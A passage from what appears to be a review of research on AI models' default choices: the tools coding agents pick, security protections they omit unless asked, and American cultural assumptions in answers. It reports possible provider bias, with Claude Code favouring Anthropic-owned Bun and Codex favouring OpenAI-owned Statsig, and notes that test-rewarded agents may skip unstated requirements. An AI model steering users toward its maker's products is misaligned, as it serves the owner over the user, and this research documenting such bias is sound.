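| Error and performance monitoring | Sentry | 63% | 56% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL | 58% | 54% |
| Login | custom code | 48% | 39% |
| Feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users) | custom code | 69% | 41% |

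A rival of Stripe can use the first column of shares to see how often it loses when the agent picks something. The second column estimates how often a request ends with the agent picking Stripe.

Ong and Vikati sum up their main result as "agents build, not buy". Custom code, which the agent writes instead of adopting an outside product, was common in 12 of the 20 categories and was the main choice in 252 answers, only 12 percent of the classified total. The report acknowledges that this count exceeds that of any named tool largely because it adds up a dozen categories, while GitHub Actions can appear in just one. A manual check of 50 of these answers found that about 80 percent were built from scratch. The label is also broad. For the Python service, it covers login code that uses existing libraries for passwords and tokens but no outside login service.

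The login requests give figures for the example in the previous section. In the Next.js project, 91 percent of the classified answers used NextAuth.js, a library made for that framework. In the Python service, all of them used custom code. In the React application, custom code was the most common choice, at 44 percent. The overall figure of 48 percent for custom login code is therefore a poor guide to the choice in a given project. Hosting also varied by project. Models chose Vercel in every classified answer for the two JavaScript web applications and Railway in 82 percent of those for Python. Some of this dependence is trivial, since an agent working in a project built on the FastAPI framework will naturally keep using FastAPI.

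Wording mattered less on average. Across the five wordings for a category, 76 percent led to the same top tool. When the researchers repeated an identical request for a package manager (the program that installs libraries), all three runs agreed 93 percent of the time, but only three of the five wordings favoured the same package manager. Someone who repeated only one wording would have seen an almost fixed default and missed how easily rephrasing changes it.

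Claude Code's defaults do not simply follow popularity. Redux, a well-known library for managing data in web applications, was never the main choice, although 23 answers mentioned it. Jest, a long-established testing tool, was the main choice in 7 of 171 answers, while the newer Vitest was the main choice in 101. The three models also differed. For database access in the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 11 of 14 classified answers, Opus 4.5 in 6 of 15 and Opus 4.6 in none of 15. In all the other classified answers, the models chose Drizzle, a newer library.

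Ong and Vikati call this a recency gradient and attribute it to more recent training data. Three models are a small sample, and Sonnet is a different line of models from Opus, so the models differ in more than age. Still, the gradient is some evidence against the expectation of Twist and colleagues that later models will keep the old preferences unless training practices change.

The authors' company, Amplifying, sells makers of developer tools measurements of how coding agents find and choose their products, so it benefits if those makers believe that agents decide which tools succeed. The authors did publish the prompts, raw answers and analysis code, so others can check the counts. Claude Code classified its own answers, and a manual check of 50 found that about 85 percent were classified correctly. The published confidence intervals don't account for these classification errors. They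 also treat each run as independent, although 73 percent of requests produced the same tool in all three runs, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

The report also claims that "the tool it picks is the tool that ships", but the test could not show this because no developers took part. A developer who asks which database to use gets advice and can decline it, while one who types "add user authentication" may get finished code. The published shares combine both kinds of request.

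### Rival agents and provider bias

*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026), the company's next comparison, gave the same requests to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3. It covered 12 categories and five projects and produced 1,470 answers. A pattern-matching program first classified the answers, and a spot check suggested that it was about 90 percent accurate. A person then reviewed every answer and corrected 224 of the classifications, or 15 percent, which suggests that small spot checks can overstate the accuracy of automatic classification.

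The two agents had the same top choice in 7 of the 12 categories. That choice was custom code in six of them and Grafana, for collecting logs, in the seventh. Custom code made up 33 percent of Claude Code's choices here, but Opus 4.6 produced it in only 11 percent of its runs in February. The categories and projects had changed since then, and the new classification counted an answer as custom whenever the agent wrote a working implementation, whatever products it mentioned. The share of custom code evidently depends heavily on what the researchers ask and how they classify the answers.

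The largest disagreements between Claude Code and Codex may reflect provider bias, a tendency to favour particular companies' products. Anthropic owns Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and OpenAI owns Statsig, a service for feature flags and experiments. Claude Code recommended Bun first in 19 of 30 answers, compared with 4 of 30 for Codex. Codex recommended Statsig first in 20 of 75 answers, compared with none for Claude Code. Codex mentioned Bun in 73 percent of its answers and Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28 percent, so unfamiliarity with the products does not explain the gaps.

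Ong calls these correlations, and the same data support that caution. Codex chose Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code close to users, in 49 percent of answers, while Claude Code chose it in 9 percent. Neither agent's maker owns Cloudflare, so a gap this large can arise without ownership.

*The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) examines a third acquisition, OpenAI's purchase of Astral, which makes the Python tools Ruff and uv. OpenAI announced the deal in March 2026. In 630 answers, the two agents picked these tools at nearly the same rate, with gaps of 4 percentage points for Ruff and 0.4 for uv. A link to a company therefore need not produce a gap, but this is a weak test of whether owners influence their models, because a deal announced that month could hardly have shaped the training of a model already in use.

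A company can also build its own services into its product. Amplifying reports that when Dots, an OpenAI agent, builds applications, it defaults to OpenAI's platform, which runs on Cloudflare. This may come from the product's design more than from anything the model learned.

Academic work on provider bias predates these comparisons. According to Twist and colleagues, *The Invisible Hand* (2025), by Xiaoyu Zhang and others, exposed such bias in generated code, including favouritism towards particular cloud services, and prompted them to look for similar preferences among libraries and languages. The choice of cloud service can matter more to a developer than the choice of library, because a service comes with a bill and a contract, and moving away from it later may take a lot of work.

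The language of the request can also change the choice. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese across five projects. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each in its maker's coding agent, and collected 1,860 answers. In English, the three models mostly agreed, and Western tools made up about 96 percent of their main choices. When a developer asked in English for a language model to build on, Kimi K3's most common recommendation was Claude. The answers changed in Chinese, which may well help the user, since someone who writes in Chinese is more likely to need a service that works in mainland China. But a developer in Shanghai who writes in English may get tools better suited to developers elsewhere.

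### The case for familiar tools

Models' preference for popular tools is defensible. A model may write better code with a library that appears thousands of times in its training data than with a superior one that rarely appears there, and the developer needs good code as well as a good library. Twist and colleagues grant that well-established, actively maintained libraries often lead to more reliable programs, and that common choices help projects work together. Popular tools are also easier to maintain, since a company that inherits a Flask application, for example, will find plenty of people who can repair it.

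The first part of that defence can be measured. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a given model writes code with a given technology, which it calls "AI coding proficiency". (The team overlaps with the one behind *The Invisible Hand*, but is not the one behind *Verbalized Sampling*.) The researchers assembled 170 Python libraries that compete in 61 kinds of task and told six models which library to use. Each model made five attempts at each of five tasks per library, which produced 25,500 programs in total. Each program's score was the average of five ratings. A language model judged correctness, efficiency and reliability, while a formula and a readability model supplied the ratings for maintainability and ease of use.

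The abstract reports quality differences of "up to 84%" between similar libraries. That figure appears to come from a single pair of programs that GPT-4o wrote for a task that involved converting map coordinates. The program using the Shapely library scored 48.83, and the one using GDAL scored 90.28. When the researchers repeated the same prompts, the gap was at most about 20 percent. Across the study, they compared 188 pairs of competing libraries on each of the six models and found a significant difference in 126 of the 1,128 comparisons, or 11 percent. For most pairs, a model wrote about equally good code with either library, so the model's familiarity with one library would be a poor reason to choose it.

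Zhang and colleagues also stress that in 86 percent of library pairs, the better library was not the same for every model. Chance would produce a similar figure, so this is not strong evidence that the right library depends on the model. If two libraries are equally good and each of six models favours one at random, all six will agree only 1 time in 32, so the better library will differ between models in 97 percent of pairs. The observed figure is lower, which suggests that some libraries are easier for models in general, but most of the differences between models could still be noise between libraries that are nearly equal.

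Claude Sonnet 4's programs tended to be correct, but it came last of the six overall because its many checks for bad input lowered its maintainability score. A developer might well prefer a program with those checks.

These comparisons also do not establish that models handle popular libraries better. Shapely and GDAL have similar numbers of stars on GitHub, so popularity does not explain the gap between them. In one case, however, GPT-4o-mini often called the wrong functions when it had to use pythreejs, a Python library for 3D graphics, and the researchers suspect that it had seen too little of the library in training. If so, this would support defaulting to familiar libraries, at least for small models and obscure libraries.

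Counting how often a model picks a tool doesn't show whether it does so because the tool is good or because the tool is common in its training data. Good tools attract users who write about them, and that writing becomes training text, so a model that recognised quality and one that merely repeated common text would both pick good tools often. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that GitHub Actions may be the best choice or only the most frequent one in the training data.

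The high-performance projects come closest to separating the two, because the models ranked C++ above Python and then wrote Python. But the comparison covered only which language each program used, not how well the program worked, and a working Python trading platform may serve its owner better than a C++ one that crashes. A decisive test would record what a model chooses when left alone, then make it do the same task with the alternative, and run both programs. Twist and colleagues did the first half and Zhang and colleagues did much of the second, on different tasks and with mostly different models.

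## Tests of omission: which unstated requirements models meet

When a model chooses a library or a programming language, a developer can find that choice in the code. A model's default can also be to leave out a safeguard. Suppose the developer in the earlier example never mentioned a limit on wrong passwords, and the model wrote a login page that accepts any number of them. The missing limit is harder for a user to see, because no line of code shows it and the page works normally until someone abuses it.

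Researchers have to list what a good result should include and check each answer against that list, because counting names can't reveal what is missing.

### The same requirement, stated and unstated

A missing weather warning in a travel answer is weak evidence about a model's defaults, since the model might omit the warning even when the prompt asks for one. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each requirement by stating it in some prompts and leaving it out of others.

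The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They assembled 20 requirements for each task, some from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o proposed the others, either by brainstorming or by examining errors in smaller models' answers. Three people per task marked the requirements they thought important, and the researchers kept those that at least one person had marked.

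Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers treated the list as a circle and moved the starting point of the selection one place along for each new prompt. This gave 20 prompts per task, with every requirement stated in ten and omitted from ten. A Python script or a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) checked the answers to 100 test inputs against all 20 requirements. A person reviewed 1,095 of the automatic judgements and agreed with 95.6 percent of them.

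The main test used GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3. Omitting a requirement lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 in the worst case. Even so, in 41.1 percent of cases a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98 percent of its answers. The rate varied a good deal by type:

| Requirements | Number | Met at 98% or better when unstated |
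|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Apply to every input | 36 | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 24 | 22.9% |
| From developers' prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| From models' errors | 25 | 21.5% |

Models often begin with a summary without being told to, and Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training builds in such widely useful habits. Conditional requirements, such as mentioning visas only for foreign trips, are harder to guess. The 70.7 percent figure for format is rough because it comes from only five requirements.

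The overall rate of 41.1 percent depends heavily on the mix of requirements. Twenty-five of the 60 came from a search for models' errors, so models often miss them, as expected. For requirements that developers had written into their own prompts, the rate was 65.2 percent. Developers evidently specify many things that models would do anyway, and only three of their 21 requirements were conditional.

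The 98 percent bar is also stricter than the checking can support. It allows two failures in 100 answers, while the human reviewer disagreed with more than four of the checker's judgements in 100. The reviewer saw a balanced sample of passes and failures, so the error rate on ordinary answers may differ, but a few wrong judgements could still push a requirement that the model always meets below the bar. Scores for conditional requirements can instead be too high, because the checker counted these requirements as met whenever they did not apply. If only 20 of 100 travellers need a visa reminder and the model never gives one, it still scores 80 percent.

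Models also met unstated requirements less consistently. The share of answers that met an unstated requirement varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. When a requirement was unstated, 5.9 percent of the updates lowered its score by more than 20 points, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the May version to write easily skimmed product descriptions when the prompt didn't ask for them.

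### Why a longer prompt is only a partial remedy

Users can state every requirement, but models meet each one less reliably when a prompt contains many. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3.

Some requirements conflict. Telling a model to write for people with little coding knowledge, for example, made it less likely to describe error handling. Yang and colleagues attribute many of the other failures to the models' limited ability to follow long instructions. For example, GPT-4o met the requirement to use analogies 81.3 points less often in the longer prompts. But the same list of requirements caps explanations at 500 words, so GPT-4o may instead have left out analogies to stay within the limit.

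Yang and colleagues call stating every requirement an "anti-pattern", but their figures suggest that it can work better than stating only half. In a repeat of the study on health advice and lesson plans, models met 83.6 percent of stated requirements and 59.5 percent of unstated ones. At those rates, models would meet about 72 percent of all requirements if a prompt stated half. Models given 19 requirements met 78.5 percent of them. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures may not cover the same models, but a developer who can list the requirements probably gains by stating them.

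The researchers also tried to shorten the prompts automatically. Their first optimiser tries different combinations of requirements and keeps the prompt that scores best across the full list of requirements. It removed about half the requirements from Llama's 19-item prompts, cut their length by 41 to 45 percent and raised the score by 3.8 points. The second has a language model rewrite the prompt and scores each version with the same requirement checks. It raised the score by 5.8 points. On travel advice, both gained less than one point. On code explanation, an ordinary optimiser without the separate requirement checks came within 0.2 points of the second one when given the same budget.

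Both optimisers start from a complete list of requirements, which a developer who overlooked one does not have. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) similarly concludes that the losses from underspecified prompts are hard to reduce without knowledge from the user.

### Do newer models guess better?

GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The repeat on health advice and lesson plans added Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from 2025. In that repeat, models met only 25.1 percent of unstated requirements at the 98 percent level, and large regressions after updates were again about twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones (4.3 against 2.3 percent). Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the full design on 2026 models.

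In the closest recent test, *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, descriptions of 98 computer chip circuits in four hardware languages. The descriptions covered what each circuit should do but not how to protect it. This resembles real practice in OpenTitan, an open chip project, where engineers list all 283 security measures in configuration files separate from the functional description.

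Without security information, the five models' designs passed 73 to 79 percent of the functional tests but only 14 to 35 percent of the security tests. When the researchers named the relevant type of weakness, the security rate rose to between 56 and 64 percent. Telling the models to write a security analysis first, without naming the weakness, produced most of that gain. Averaged over the five models, security passes rose from 23 to 54 percent with this instruction and to 59 percent when the prompt named the weakness. The models could work out much of what was missing but did not do so unprompted, much as the models in the language tests ranked C++ first and then wrote Python. Functional passes fell from 76 to 60 percent when the prompt named the weakness, but the share of designs that passed both kinds of test rose from 19 to 50 percent. The researchers had switched off the models' extended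 reasoning, which may have made the original gap larger.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether models respond correctly when a person's preferences do not settle what to do, and it found a similar gap in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra's responses passed all the checks 51 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the time when the prompt stated what they had to contain. Much of the original failure therefore came from what the prompt left out, even though Astra is one of the most capable models available.

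Newer models do not always meet unstated requirements more often than older ones. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated expectations, such as checking for backups before deleting old documents. GPT-5 met every expectation in 44.9 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.1 in 20.5 percent and GPT-5.2 in 33.7 percent. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, reached only 48.3 percent, but the researchers had kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed, so models should do better on ordinary requests. At least one leading model also had to pass each task. The researchers do not name GPT-5.1 among the models used for that check, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but they do name GPT-5.2, which still did worse than GPT-5.

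### Security that the developer did not ask for

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, applied a smaller test of omission to coding agents. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 on two starter projects, one built on FastAPI and one on Next.js, with three sessions for each pairing. In each of the 12 sessions, the agent received six requests in sequence: accounts and login, file uploads, search, administrator controls, signed messages from an outside service, and preparation for public release. The researchers then ran 33 scripted attacks and checks against the finished application. Twenty-five tested requirements in the requests, such as rejecting users without a valid login, and eight tested protections that the requests never mentioned:

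| Unstated protection | Sessions with it |
|---|---|
| Login does not reveal who has an account | 12 of 12 |
| Users cannot reach files outside the intended folder (path traversal) | 12 of 12 |
| Negative page numbers cause no fault | 12 of 12 |
| Very weak passwords refused | 3 of 12 |
| Limit on repeated failed logins | 0 of 12 |
| Three security headers (instructions to the browser), tested separately | 0 of 12 each |

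Claude Code passed 41.7 percent of these checks and Codex 39.6 percent. These scores are poor estimates of how secure the agents' defaults are in general. Seven of the eight protections were either always present or always absent, so a different set of checks could have produced almost any score. The wording of the requests may also have helped with some of the protections that always appeared. For example, the upload request required the job's identifier in the filename, which leaves less room for a user to choose a dangerous name.

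The missing protections are more significant because the last request was for an application ready for public use, so a developer could reasonably expect a limit on password guesses. Some companies add such limits and headers elsewhere, for instance in the service that hosts the application, so their absence from the code is not always a fault. But the agents had no evidence of such a service, and a developer who assumed that "production" included these protections would have been wrong in all 12 sessions.

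The framework supplied some of the protections that the requests did state. On FastAPI, Claude Code passed 96 percent of the 25 stated checks in every session and Codex passed 92 percent. On Next.js, they averaged 73 and 75 percent, and individual sessions ranged from 56 to 92 percent. Ong and Vikati trace about half of the difference between the frameworks to six checks that FastAPI's standard components handle automatically. On Next.js the agents had to write those parts themselves, and in two of three sessions Claude Code's upload page accepted a file type the request had ruled out. An agent that picks the framework therefore also picks which protections come with it. Framework defaults can also expose information. FastAPI publishes a description of an application's functions by default, and both agents left it open to the public.

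When the agents did write security code, they wrote it differently. Claude Code used the bcrypt library to protect stored passwords in all six of its sessions, while Codex always used functions built into Python or Node.js. Both approaches can be sound. For login tokens, the report's prose and its per-session table disagree. According to the table, Claude Code used a library in all six sessions, including PyJWT in two (four according to the prose). Codex used a library in three sessions (two according to the prose) and wrote its own token code in two, and the remaining session is unclear. The table is more reliable because it lists every session, but three runs per pairing are too few to estimate precise rates for any of these choices.

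In a much larger test from the security consultancy IOActive, *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, Flood (2026) sent 730 coding requests that did not mention security to each of 27 configurations of models and coding applications, producing 19,710 samples. Automatic detectors scored each sample as secure, partly secure or vulnerable. The average security score was 59.8 percent in the ranking table, although the report also gives 58.1 and 58.9 percent. Limits on repeated requests were missing in 98.8 percent of the 81 relevant tests, which agrees with the 0 of 12 in the smaller study. The 81 tests used only three requests, each sent to all 27 configurations.

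IOActive sells security reviews and recommends more of them, so it has an interest in alarming results. The rankings also raise doubts about the detectors. StarCoder2, a small open model from 2024, scored 62.8 percent, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 59.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.9. Security defaults may have improved little as models became more capable. Weaker models may also have written simpler or broken programs in which the detectors flagged fewer problems, since the score did not depend on whether a program worked. Comparing a model with a product built on it is more useful. GPT-5.4 scored 78.7 percent inside the Codex application, 19 points more than on its own, so the product around a model can change its defaults considerably.

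### When the developer does ask for security

In IOActive's test, adding "write secure code" lowered the scores of seven of the nine models that received it and raised those of the two Claude models by four to six points. The phrase does not specify which safeguard is missing. Specific requirements helped more in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026). Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, wrote programs for 59 Python tasks with and without relevant requirements from Farinha's own security manual. With the requirements, the share of tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1 to 78.0 percent. So in many of the original failures, the model could write the safeguard but had not been told to include it.

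The share of tasks that also passed all the functional tests rose less, from 20.3 to 30.5 percent, and that increase could be due to chance. On a second set of 28 web applications, the number that were both working and secure rose from 17 to 18. Some of the stricter programs failed because they rejected things that the functional tests depended on. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a five-character password that the task had never mentioned. The safeguard broke a different unstated requirement, which is a reasonable argument for agents to be cautious about adding protections that nobody requested.

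Agents may learn this sort of caution. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, notes that an agent may recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it. Training that rewards code for passing tests does not reward behaviour that the tests do not cover, and the standing instructions of coding agents often call for minimal changes. That would fit Ong and Vikati's sessions, where both agents mostly built only what the requests described.

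### Why users miss an absence

A developer who reads the code may still not notice that a safeguard is missing. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test by DryRun Security, which makes an automatic code reviewer. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini each built two applications without security guidance. Every project contained code to limit repeated requests, but no agent had connected it to the application. A developer who searched for the safeguard would have found it and had good reason to believe it worked. DryRun used its own product to find the problems and benefits if other tools look inadequate, but Ong and Vikati got similar results with independent tools. Five code scanners found nothing in any of their 12 sessions, including those whose applications failed the scripted attacks. Such scanners mostly look for known bad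 patterns, so they have nothing to match when a limit on login attempts is missing.

Repeating a request does not reliably expose the gap either. When IOActive ran the same tests five times on each model, 13.8 percent of the tests got a perfect score in one run and zero in another. A developer might see the safeguard in a trial run and then ship a version without it.

Yang and colleagues calculate how many answers someone would have to read to find an unmet requirement. The chance that one answer reveals the problem is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement applies, that the model violates it, and that the reader notices. The number of answers needed to find it with probability p_s is

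N = log(1 − p_s) / log(1 − p_relevant · p_violated · p_noticed)

If a requirement applies to 20 percent of inputs and the model violates it on half of those, a reader who notices every violation has a 10 percent chance of finding the problem in each answer. That reader needs 29 answers to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A reader who notices half of the violations needs 59, and one who notices a tenth of them needs 299.

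## Cultural and demographic assumptions in tests without a stated setting

Researchers can check whether code limits login attempts. A short story about a wedding is harder to score when the user hasn't specified a setting, because no country is the correct one. The model has to choose a country, names, ages and a spelling of "colour", or write vaguely enough to avoid them. To find out which choices it favours, researchers need a baseline for comparison.

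Researchers have mainly used three methods. Some give models a questionnaire about values and compare the replies with those of national populations. Others ask for open-ended writing and measure which country it most resembles. Still others hold a conversation with few clues about the user and see which country and customs the model assumes. Nearly all use countries to stand for cultures, which ignores the differences within a country.

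### Value surveys

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey designed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede and a colleague, which describes a national culture by its scores on six dimensions. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and two versions of DeepSeek-V3. Each completed the survey 50 times with no country mentioned, and another 50 times for each of six countries named in the system prompt: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. The score for "power distance", which concerns relations between bosses and employees and between citizens and government, is

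PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the average answer to question 7, the other m terms follow the same pattern, and C is a constant that puts the middle of the range at 50. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the absolute differences on all six dimensions.

When no country was mentioned, five of the eight models gave answers closest to the United States, at distances from 52 (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 114 (Claude Opus 4). Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. China was the country furthest from the answers of the two DeepSeek models, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

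Naming a country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models, while Llama 3.1's rose by 27 percent. When the prompt named the United States, GPT-5's distance from the American scores fell only from 87 to 83, as one would expect if its answers were already close to those scores. When the prompt named France, the models' combined distance from the French scores rose by 14 percent, and all eight gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

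"Nearest" here means nearest of six countries, and Canada or Germany might have been closer. The distances are also sensitive to small changes in the answers. If a model's average answer to question 7 moved by one point, its power distance score would move by 35, almost a third of Claude Opus 4's distance from the United States. Luther and Brown report that one or two questions account for most of the variation in each dimension. Changing the constant C also shifts a model relative to every country at once. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that several models lean toward American answers, but not enough for a fine ranking. It is also weak evidence about ordinary requests, since few users ask a model how important national pride is.

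### Open-ended writing

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied creative writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable idea, such as olive oil or British politics. They ran 4,334 statements about customs in 22 places through the model and kept the features that best predicted the place. They averaged these features for each place to create its profile. They then gave the model writing prompts with no clue about a country and matched each answer to the most similar profile.

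For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, 33.1 percent of the answers were closest to the United States and 26.9 percent to the United Kingdom. An even split across the 22 places would give each about 4.5 percent. When the prompt included "I am from" and the name of a country, the shares fell to 19.8 and 15.5 percent.

The even split is a fair target for these later figures because they pool the answers for all 22 places. The United States still had more than four times its even share. The excess for the United Kingdom is less certain because England and Scotland had their own profiles, and an answer about England that matches the United Kingdom is hardly a mistake. If all the answers about England and Scotland matched the United Kingdom, its correct share would be 3 in 22, or 13.6 percent.

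The model could write more varied answers than these. The researchers strengthened a country's features inside Gemma-2-9B without naming the country, then compared the results with ordinary answers to prompts that named it. Two other language models judged the answers written with strengthened features more faithful to the country's culture in 48 percent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 percent. Some of the missing local detail was therefore available to the model, but naming the country did not elicit it.

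The method matches every answer to a country, even a story with no cultural detail. The 33.1 percent is therefore not the share of stories set in America, and a reader might see nothing American in many of the stories it counts.

### Inferring the country from a conversation

A conversation usually contains some clues about the user. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, varied the number of clues in 4,992 conversations built around 172 images. In a typical conversation, the user shows a picture of a thermometer and asks for the temperature. Earlier turns might mention a French shop or a phone number in the French format, name the country, or give no clue. The researchers checked whether the model used the right units for the user's country and, separately, asked it where the user was from.

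When asked for the user's country without any clues, models most often answered that it was unknown. The country they named most often was the United States. Models differed sharply. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B answered "United States" 94 percent of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not name a country.

Yet the models mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use day to day, and prices in US dollars. None of the ten countries in the study combines the two. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite used dollars every time. Word frequency in training text may explain the dollars, because "USD" appeared about twice as often in a large text collection as all the other currencies in the study combined. It does not explain the metric speeds, since about 70 percent of the speed units in such text were imperial. Metric units may be a sensible default because they suit most of the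 world's users.

Models evidently do not always base their answers on the country they name. If z in the formula at the start of this report is the user's country, a model that put 94 percent of its probability on the United States and chose units accordingly would mostly answer in Fahrenheit, feet and miles. With one clue, the best models of each family identified the country about 80 percent of the time, and with two they were almost always right, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap for the larger models. The coding models that ranked C++ first and then wrote Python had a similar problem, and a similar instruction helped.

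### Why multiple-choice and free answers disagree

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries in two formats, one with fixed answers, like a survey, and one that asks for advice in the model's own words. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand presents a plan with several errors. The documented norm is to avoid direct criticism, so the right choice is to point out the errors indirectly. In the fixed format, the model picks between direct and indirect criticism. In the free format, it writes its own advice, and two other models judge whether that advice follows the norm.

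I corrected the middle column below for guessing. If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of two-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

| Model and prompt | Two options | Corrected for guessing | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no country | 69.9% | 39.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, no country | 77.8% | 55.6% | 40.4% |
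| Qwen-3.5-27B, no country | 75.9% | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country named | 75.6% | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, country named | 83.7% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, country named | 87.3% | 74.6% | 74.5% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the documented behaviour far more often than they produce it. That is true of the raw scores, but much of the difference could arise because random guessing would score 50 percent on the choice task. Correcting for chance is only a rough adjustment, since a model that lacks the right norm may follow its usual habit instead of guessing at random.

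In another condition, the researchers left out the country and told the model what people valued in the situation, such as avoiding offence. Gemma-3-12B then chose the right option 94.1 percent of the time but wrote the right advice only 60.8 percent of the time. Guessing can't explain the whole gap, because the two formats still differ by 27 points after correcting for it. The options are probably part of the reason. They show that the choice is between direct and indirect criticism, whereas in a free answer the model has to identify directness as relevant. It may instead give harmless general advice about feedback that misses the norm.

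The free answers also show the default more clearly. With no country mentioned, these answers followed the documented norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points, mostly by improving the answers for the other countries. Across all 75 countries, naming the country raised scores on free answers by 14.5 to 22.8 points, but on two-option questions by only 5.7 to 11.4. A researcher using only two-option questions would have underestimated how much users gain by naming their country.

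### One Western default or several

The evidence so far suggests that models mainly assume the United States, with some exceptions. *Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) tested whether this pattern holds for metaphors. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write 600 metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom. For each idea, it wrote 20 with no culture mentioned in the prompt and 20 for each of five countries: the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil. The researchers then converted the metaphors into points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and measured whether the unlabelled ones were nearer the American ones than those of the other four countries.

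Of the 20 comparisons, six favoured the United States, two favoured another country and 12 showed no significant difference. For death, the unlabelled metaphors were closer to the American ones than to those of China, India or Brazil. For family there was no difference. For success they were closer to Japan's than to the American ones, and for freedom they were closer to Brazil's. These last two results are weak evidence of a non-American default, because both passed only the 5 percent threshold and 20 comparisons will commonly produce a result or two like that by chance.

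The results for death have a different weakness. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky. Most of the metaphors for China described a leaf falling back to its roots. These images are so distinctive that the unlabelled metaphors may be far from both sets without being especially American.

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that defaults differ between models. They trained a second model to describe in words what a model's internal activity represents at each stage of processing a question, such as one about school cafeteria food in Ethiopia. The descriptions often named a wrong country before settling on the right one. For Llama-3.1-8B the wrong country was most often Japan, whichever of ten countries the question was about, while for Gemma-3-4B it was usually the United States. These countries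 do not necessarily appear in the model's answer, and the second model may itself be biased towards saying "Japan" when the signal is weak. However, Yu and colleagues cite similar evidence from models' written answers in Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, where models that failed to mention the relevant culture tended to refer to Japan, the United States or India.

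The result can depend as much on the method as on the model. Llama-3.1-8B leans toward Japan in this test, but Arif and colleagues found that naming the United States changed its internal state less than naming any other country, which suggests an American default. Khanuja and colleagues report that the models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, showed much the same trend toward English-speaking countries as Gemma-2-9B. In the value survey, the much larger Llama 3.1 was nearest Iran. "Western default" fairly describes many of these results taken together, but it poorly predicts what a particular model will assume about a particular detail.

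### What to compare a default with

The 33.1 percent of Gemma-2-9B's answers that were closest to the United States looks excessive next to an even split. Other comparisons are just as reasonable and lead to different verdicts:

| Comparison | Expected US share | Verdict on 33.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Even split over 22 places | 4.5% | About 7 times too high |
| Population of those places | About 8% | About 4 times too high |
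| Their native speakers of English | More than half | Too low |
| One user who wants an American setting | 100% | Wrong in two answers out of three |
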